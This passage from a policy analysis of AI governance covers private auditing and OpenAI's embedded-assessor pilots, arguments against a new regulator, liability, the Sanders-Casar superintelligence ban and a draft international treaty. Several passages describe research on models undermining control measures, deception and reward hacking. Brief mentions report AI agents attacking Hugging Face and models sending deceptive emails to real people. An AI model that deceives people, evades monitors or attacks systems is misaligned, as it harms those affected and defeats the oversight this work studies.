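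An AI body would have to protect state secrets, which FINRA's inspections don't produce. Its test results could show how to misuse a model, and its access to every developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances in the intelligence community to help make the tests realistic, but they don't want the government to write them. They would also set up tiered disclosure before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when the limits are undefined. A private body would need strong security to receive any of this material, which would reduce its advantage in speed and cost.

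The body could lack legitimacy among people who have no seat on its board. Allied governments would be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Much of the American public would also distrust a body that tested for the dangers that companies and security agencies worry about but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The proposal would give seats to allies and public interest groups, and protect funding for assessments of effects on people's rights. This would widen the body's support, but a review covering privacy and inequality as well as bioweapons might not fit into 30 days. The broader studies would probably have to continue after release.

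Nguyen and colleagues observe that developers now decide, release by release, what evaluators see. They propose multi-year agreements that cover both funding and access, including access to internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Such a contract would be more dependable than voluntary access, but a company could still refuse to renew it, and only a law could oblige a company that had never signed.

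Hiring and keeping skilled evaluators is part of the same problem, because they can usually earn more at the companies they evaluate. A job at an auditor can also become a route to one at a developer. The paper suggests stable careers, scholarships in return for years of service, and conflict-of-interest rules. It also suggests letting companies lend engineers to build the shared tools. This would help a new body start quickly, but the engineers would know the tools' weaknesses when they returned to their companies.

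Measurement is probably the hardest of the five, because money and good rules can't solve it alone. Tests become too easy within months, nobody reports the uncertainty in results, and a developer may change a model the week after it is certified. When METR measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on METR's own judgments. A regulator that attached a pass mark to such a number would be relying on those judgments, perhaps without knowing it.

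For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and describe early results as provisional. An auditor can check whether alarms go off and whether staff respond, even when it can't measure how dangerous a model is. But a company can follow an excellent process and still produce a dangerous model, so a certificate of good process is weak grounds for telling the public that a model is safe.

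### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

OpenAI has already begun a trial of private auditing. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give employee-level access to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a company. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups involved.

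OpenAI links the work to its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each group's access depends on its task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

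Apollo will publish two reports, according to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee tells it, such as that staff routinely ignore a certain alarm, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

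Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot, which lasts six weeks from early December. Staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, as well as many transcripts and some safety documents. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

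OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. If Transluce found that an internal model was dangerous, the committee would know but the public would not. A longer assessment with broader access is due in early 2027.

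METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but have not decided what it will cover.

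Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will use its tools to monitor and correct training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work, which seems fair. The work could make the models safer, but a group that helps to train a model is poorly placed to audit it.

### How far this is from an employee's access

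Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

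Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control over much of the investigation. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The article compares this with a standard METR set out in October, under which outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms Transluce published support much of the criticism.

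OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. This is a reasonable defence of a first trial, because a company has good reasons to protect its secrets and vet people who enter its offices, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier.

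Three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, and whom OpenAI recently fired, think the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, according to thezvi. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, after Altman's public promise. Their dismissals, which OpenAI reportedly based on improper sharing of information with outside collaborators, may also discourage current employees from speaking openly to assessors.

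The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's access. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The pilots mainly evaluate models, tests and monitors, whereas a supervised auditor in California would mainly verify a company's conduct. METR had asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents, which would have come closer to verification. ITPro reported that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI that same week and claimed that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

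A law could take several of these decisions away from the developer. It could let a supervising agency settle disputes about access, let the developer vet staff only for security, and give the agency the unredacted report that now goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The agency would not have to do the testing itself.

Wider access would also give auditors more material than they could read. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry, later wrote that the AI agents helping with the analysis often produced findings that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Auditors with employee-level access for months would face the same problem on a much larger scale, so a supervising agency would have to ask how they had checked their AI tools.

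## The case against a new control body

A civilian regulator, a security agency with a veto and a system of supervised auditors would each need new powers from Congress. Some critics think Congress should not grant them, for different reasons. The Trump administration and libertarian think tanks fear that an AI regulator would be too powerful. Others would leave the work to the agencies that already regulate medicine, finance and aviation. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants regulators to be able to challenge the largest technology companies, doubts that an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would be strong enough.

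### Delay, rivals and retaliation

The Trump administration considered pre-release approval before rejecting it. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, much like new drugs. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) recounts that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, later said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". By July an outgoing White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was ruling out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

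Officials mainly object that a new control body could slow the industry's growth. Trump has promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned in November that 535 legislators could write a regulation that "could kill the industry" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

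Castro argues that government approval would be too slow for AI, because developers produce new models within months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. While American companies waited for permission, foreign developers would keep developing their own models, and anyone could download the open-weight ones. Castro prefers fixing the insecure software that hackers already exploit and giving CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers.

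The comparison with aircraft overstates the likely delay, since the American AI Security Act would limit the NSA's review to 60 days. The point about rivals is stronger when foreign models are only a few weeks behind, because holding back a model that is very good at hacking then achieves little. If they are a year behind, holding the model back gives defenders a year to make the repairs Castro wants.

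In an argument reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET says that barriers to release would do nothing about the risks of internal use, and would lengthen the time a company has a powerful model that outside experts can't examine. A regulator with access to internal models could avoid this problem.

Critics also fear that officials would abuse the power to approve models. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects that an approval office would punish companies the government dislikes. The James Madison Institute argues that if only the government stands between a developer and its revenue, an administration can demand concessions in return for approval. Because models produce text and images, those concessions could include changes to what a model tells its users.

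David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, predicts that a federal AI department would make developers deal with "disinformation" before it let them release a model (Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026)). Some Democrats do want such a department, including Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, who campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could block releases. But Sacks is guessing that it would censor models, and the American AI Security Act would have reviewers check whether models help with cyberattacks and weapons.

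American law also strongly disfavors prior restraint, which means requiring permission to publish. Castro groups AI models with software and publishing, where the law usually punishes harm after it occurs. The Cato Institute worries that even voluntary standards and private audits could push developers to restrict lawful speech. It suggests that a law's duties should be content-neutral and apply only to a short list of catastrophic harms. That would answer much of the objection, since testing whether a model can break into a water system does not involve judging the political views it expresses. Instructions for making a pathogen are a harder case because the text itself is dangerous.

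The best reply to the fear of abuse is that, as ARI argues, the government already blocks models without clear rules. Sexton likewise writes that a standing government veto is "already the status quo". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that two weeks after the government used export controls against Anthropic in June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Michael has since vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

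Londoño largely agrees. He calls the present arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than formal licensing, because a statutory process would at least involve published reasons and a chance to appeal. He wants Congress to create a process that covers only significant risks. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he adds that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto, which he sees as an opening for light-touch rules. The Center for American Progress, which is well to his left, would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

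Congress could also forbid the use of export controls and similar powers against models at home and create nothing in their place, which would fit libertarian principles better than a new statute. Such a ban would probably not last, because a president who believed that a model could shut down a power grid would look for a legal way to stop it. The realistic choice is therefore between rules and discretion, as Sexton suggests. Rules would still leave room for abuse, since an official who disliked a company could look harder for faults in its models.

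Regulation may also protect the largest developers from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Revenue thresholds like California's help by exempting small companies, although a growing company would still face the full cost of compliance once it passed the threshold.

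### Governing by use and by sector

A single language model might summarise a patient's records, help decide on a loan and draft instructions for an aircraft mechanic. A mistake means something different in each case, and the agencies that regulate medicine, banking and aviation already know what to look for. Supporters of the sector approach would therefore regulate each use separately instead of regulating the model itself.

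The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, gave an early statement of this view in its May 2023 draft memo, *Options for an AI Governance Entity*. It held that AI should be "governed by sector and outcomes", and that regulation should concentrate on uses with serious consequences, good or bad. The memo lists the drawbacks of a standalone agency, which could be slow and expensive to set up, struggle to find staff, and pull regulation away from agencies with deep expertise, but it does not oppose a new authority.

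The Trump administration has made a firmer version its official position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, recommends that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Congress should instead rely on existing regulators and standards led by industry. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses this as the basis for a federal law. The framework does not bind anyone, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out. Singapore takes a similar approach with voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors, according to Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*

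Michael considers existing laws more than sufficient for AI developers, based on his own reading and what Ferguson told him (Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026)). On 4 November he promised the Super Intelligence Force would publish a list of those laws within a week or two, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The list would help test his claim by showing which harms no agency covers.

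The sector approach works well once somebody has decided what a model is for, but a developer finishes a general-purpose model before most of its uses exist. A bank examiner would first encounter it when a bank wanted to use it, and by then the developer might have been running it internally for months. The examiner would have no reason to check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. If all the sector agencies tested for such dangers, they would repeat one another's work and compete for the same few specialists.

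Some harms fall outside every regulated sector. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working in a field such as medicine or lending, so no sector regulator had been responsible for the test. Prosecutors or the FTC could only investigate afterwards. SCSP anticipated this problem in 2023. It wrote that one advantage of a standalone agency was that fewer matters would slip through "jurisdictional cracks". It also considered an office under the President, which could coordinate the agencies but not regulate. The Super Intelligence Force has much the same limitation.

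One office could test general models while the sector agencies kept control of their uses. If the office found that a model sometimes invented drug doses, for example, it would tell the FDA, which would decide what to do about a hospital product that used the model. This would preserve most of what supporters of the sector approach value. It could even be compatible with the White House's objection to a new rulemaking body if Congress gave CAISI a right of access but no power to write rules. CAISI would then have to rely on others to stop a dangerous model.

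### The trouble with drug-style approval

The FDA's power comes from the rule that companies cannot market a drug without its approval. The AI Now Institute thinks this power is essential to the FDA's success, but doubts that a new agency could easily gain the same power over AI.

One difficulty is deciding whom the agency would regulate, which the institute calls its perimeter. The FDA's authority begins when a company markets a drug, but AI has no equally clear moment for regulation to begin. If the agency covered companies that build AI systems for internal use, it would cover Walmart. Many companies buy a model and adjust it, so the agency would also have to decide who was responsible for the result. A compute threshold would be clear but might cover the wrong systems, because the danger depends heavily on where people use them. When the institute was writing, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP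 excluded every model in operation.

A new agency could also weaken existing ones. Congress would have to define its jurisdiction. The institute expects this to mean moving projects and responsibilities out of agencies that already deal with AI, or arranging for them to collaborate. For example, the FDA could lose some of the staff who understand AI in medical devices in a transfer.

The courts are another obstacle. In *Loper Bright* (June 2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance. If a law let an agency block "unsafe" models without defining the word, a developer could ask a judge to decide what it meant, and the judge would not have to accept the agency's answer. The institute advises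 Congress to give the agency express authority to interpret such terms, but warns that even this might not survive a challenge.

The institute also worries that the industry could capture the regulator. It cites an estimate that company fees fund 65% of the FDA's work, and notes that the agency negotiates with the industry over how to spend them. ControlAI's proposed regulator might depend on similar fees.

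Approval can mislead people if the agency can't judge the product. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, after trials that measure its effects on patients. A general-purpose AI model has no single use that such a trial could test. Customers might still take approval as proof of safety and use the model less carefully, and a developer could cite the approval in court.

Supporters of a regulator have a fairly good answer to the question of which companies it would oversee. It could cover only the handful of developers above thresholds of compute and revenue, as SB 53 does, and leave out companies like Walmart. Oversight could start when a model enters internal use rather than when it reaches the market. Existing agencies would lose little, because none of them tests frontier models for catastrophic risks as part of its sector work. The problem of misleading approval is harder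 to solve. A regulator could announce only which faults it had looked for and whether it had found them, but companies would probably still advertise their models as "approved".

### Liability and the other substitutes

Without a new body, the United States would depend on existing agencies, lawsuits, disclosure, whistleblowers and companies' promises. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argues that enforcers could do much more with existing laws. In an interview with WBOI, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she names the laws against deceptive practices, hacking and defective products. In *Slippery slop*, she adds that several judges have let lawsuits against AI companies proceed past their first stage. But she does not regard existing law as enough, since she also wants Congress to consider compulsory testing and independent supervision.

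Liability deters harm by making the developer pay for it. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 4%. The safeguard would reduce the damages the developer can expect to pay by $60 million (6% of $1 billion), so the developer would save money by installing it. The developer, which usually understands its own system best, decides whether to install the safeguard, and no official has to approve the model or know how the safeguard works.

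This fails when the damage is more than the company can pay. A $5 billion safeguard that halved a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would be worth 0.5% of $10 trillion, or $50 billion, to society. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth at most 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, to its owners. They would save money by leaving it out, even though it is worth ten times its cost to society. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, because the insurer would want to inspect the developer before covering it, but no insurer could pay for a $10 trillion loss.

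Liability also fails when victims can't prove who caused the harm. If they could prove it only one time in ten, the $50 million safeguard in the first example would save the developer $6 million in expected damages, so it would no longer be worth buying. Proof would be difficult after a biological attack, for example, if the attacker had used textbooks, several chatbots and a modified open-weight model running on a private computer. Liability suits incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which was much easier to trace because the stolen credentials matched, and which caused damage well within OpenAI's means.

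Even when the cause is clear, a victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer didn't take reasonable care, and courts have few settled standards for frontier AI. The parties may also dispute whether the developer is protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what other people post. The AI Now Institute reports that some legal scholars expect it won't protect tools like ChatGPT, which create their own content. Khan concedes that cases could take a long time, and a developer may release several new models before a court rules on the first.

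Criminal law can add some pressure. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the guidance emphasises limits on what automated systems may do, continuous monitoring and independent testing. Prosecutors already weigh compliance when they decide how to handle a company's misconduct, so the guidance gives executives a reason to improve their controls. But it creates no new offence, and prosecutors would normally apply it only after something had gone wrong. Bracewell reports that the department's AI task force also has the job of advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

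Disclosure and whistleblower laws can work earlier. An employee may know about a danger months before an outside inspector could find it. Tam notes that Connecticut has passed a narrow law that covers internal channels for reporting risks and protects whistleblowers, alongside the broader laws in California, New York and Illinois. But these laws depend on someone recognising the danger, which OpenAI's on-call staff did not do on 27 June. Company commitments, such as the White House Accord that Khan calls "laughably toothless", are weaker still, since a company can usually abandon them without penalty.

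Congress could adopt these tools and also create a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable law in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so victims could presumably still sue under that law. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants both liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A regulator's published standards would also help judges, who could compare a developer's precautions with them.

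## The case for an authority that enforces an international halt

A regulator, a security agency or a supervised auditor would let developers keep building more capable models, subject to checks. Supporters of an international halt think those checks could come too late, because by the time testers found that a finished model was dangerous, they might already have lost control of it. A model that escaped human control could also endanger people everywhere, so an American regulator could block such a model and still not protect Americans from one built abroad. Supporters therefore want governments to agree on a limit well below the point of danger. National authorities would enforce the limit at home, and an international body would let each country prove to the others that it was complying.

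The argument rests on two disputed claims, that developers could build superintelligence fairly soon and that nobody could control it. But a halt has a practical advantage even for people who are unsure about both. A regulator that approves models one at a time has to judge how dangerous each one is, and today's tests measure that poorly. Under a halt, officials would mostly count the operations used in training, which is easier to define than danger. However, a limit on training operations would also stop many harmless models.

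### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar announced the American version of this idea on 3 September 2026 and released the bill's text on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States, pause work on other advanced models, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

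The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. At the announcement, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could arguably have covered chatbots already on sale. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the later text as covering systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition is narrower, but someone would still have to decide which people to compare the system with and how to count domains.

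The pause has a clearer boundary, since it would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by switching number formats. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

The pause would start immediately. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. The pause would also seem to stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a faulty safeguard, unless the department made an exception.

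It would end when the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it publicly.

Tying the pause to staffing makes its length hard to predict. Under the American AI Security Act, an underfunded reviewer would miss its deadline and the model could go ahead. Under this proposal, an underfunded department would prolong the pause for the whole industry, so Congress could extend it indefinitely by withholding money. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules.

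The bill also covers systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Casar says the bill would ban these systems, but according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which sounds more like fixing the systems than banning them. The difference matters because some current models would probably fail a strict test. In Britain's trials in July, for example, models sent deceptive emails to real people. Casar also wants to halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, according to the sponsors' release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Developers already use their models for much of that work.

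Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A very rich developer might treat a fine, such as one under the AI Act, as a business cost, but it could not treat dissolution that way. Prosecutors and judges could also be reluctant to use such a severe penalty, especially against a company whose models hospitals and banks rely on.

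Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass Congress. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Neither had become law by November 2026. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original co-sponsor, wants Democrats to make the pause and the ban a priority from the first day of the next Congress.

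The department could stop only developers within American reach. The bill would require it to work with the State Department to seek international agreements, and would make it US policy to use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built elsewhere. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He also says that no other industry is governed by voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument against self-regulation, but it does not address concerns about foreign developers.

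### What each country would do under a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, argued for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses, but the text is detailed enough to show what the institutions would have to do.

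Aaron Scher and colleagues at the same institute proposed a closely related agreement in their November 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training, and inspectors would verify the limits by tracking chips. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but accept that the political will does not yet exist.

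The website's draft sets these limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No international oversight |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The country reports the run in advance and the international agency can monitor, refuse or pause it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The ban would begin at roughly three times that amount, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. The agency could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles if two-thirds of its council agreed. Developers could generally keep running their existing models but could not train much better ones.

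To enforce these limits, each country would first have to find its chips. The draft covers any linked set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, the national authority would locate every such set, move it to a site declared to the international agency, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agency certified that they had been destroyed.

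A group of 16 H100s would remain outside the monitored sites. At full theoretical speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, or six months at a more realistic 40% of full speed. The rule would therefore be much better at preventing secret training of a large model from scratch than at preventing illegal further training of an existing model, such as an open-weight or stolen one.

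Next, the country would admit inspectors to the declared sites. They could stay there continuously, install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work elsewhere to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If the agency could not verify what a set of chips was doing, even because monitoring technology was inadequate, the operator would have to switch them off.

The authority would also police research, because better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations. The draft restricts work on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites or consumer hardware, and on faster AI chips. The agency would divide this research into controlled work, which countries must monitor, and banned work, which nobody may fund, teach or publish.

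Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* requires each country to assign this task to a new or existing domestic agency. The agency would explain the restrictions to researchers, punish violations, and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. International staff could interview former AI researchers, monitor where they live and work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

The draft cites David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, to suggest how few people this might involve. In 2025, he estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Many more people could probably make a useful improvement to one, so the authority would have to watch a larger group.

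### What the international agency would do

The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All member countries would meet at least once a year to set policy and the budget. An Executive Council would take most decisions by majority vote. Its 15 seats would go to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A director-general would run the technical staff.

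Suppose a member country planned to train a medical model with 10^23 FLOP. It would send the agency the training code and give agency staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead. But the agency could extend the review as often as it liked, and the country's only recourse would be to appeal against the delay. During the run, the agency could ask for saved versions of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. The 30-day review in this draft therefore gives developers much less assurance than the one in the American AI Security Act.

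The agency would also look for sites that no country had declared. It could use satellite pictures and other intelligence from member states, as well as reports from whistleblowers. Members would have to offer these whistleblowers asylum. If there were credible evidence, a majority of the council could order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, known as a challenge inspection. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council voted to change the limit. The inspected country would have to approve the inspectors, so the agency would need lists of acceptable people in advance to prevent disputes over names from using up the 24 hours.

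A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

The council could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres. These are supposed to be a last resort, but a member state with "credible evidence" could act without waiting for a recommendation, and the council would review the action afterwards. The evidence could be wrong, and the state judging it might be a rival of the target.

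Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, even one taken against them. The draft also permits attacks on countries that never joined, which would not be bound by this promise. The drafters cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and states have long disputed how far it allows them to strike first. A nuclear-armed target would probably retaliate regardless of the treaty.

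A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving.

### The atomic agency before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for such a body. Under the standard agreement for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, a government declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Operators keep accounts of the material, and IAEA inspectors compare those accounts with their own measurements. Seals and cameras help them detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. If this information is not enough, the agency can request a special inspection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the agency's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300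 facilities.

The IAEA cannot punish a country. Its Board of Governors can find that a country has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the five permanent members can veto either step.

Iraq had signed such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA already inspected, in buildings its inspectors did not visit. The IAEA had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but it had little ability to find out whether they were complete.

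The IAEA changed its approach. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared places, and the agency began to use more intelligence from member states. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places, often with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples to detect uranium enrichment, which leaves traces that are hard to clean away.

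The draft AI treaty applies several of these lessons from the start. It would require searches for undeclared sites as well as checks on declared ones, and new chips would be tracked from the factory so that a secret stock could not easily build up. But chips sold before the treaty took effect would be harder to track, because a government could leave some of them off its first register. Past training runs would also be harder to detect than past uranium enrichment, which a swab can reveal even in an empty building, because a training run leaves no comparable trace once the chips and files are gone.

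North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. In 1993 the IAEA found discrepancies in the country's accounts and asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze part of the programme for some years, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. That treaty requires only three months' notice and does not make a departing country give up its facilities. The AI draft's exit terms would close this gap on paper, but a government determined to leave might ignore them too.

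### What past treaties suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked beyond the IAEA at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They found that who carried out the inspections depended heavily on how many countries were involved. Countries inspected each other in 95% of cases under two-country treaties, while an institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases under treaties among three or more.

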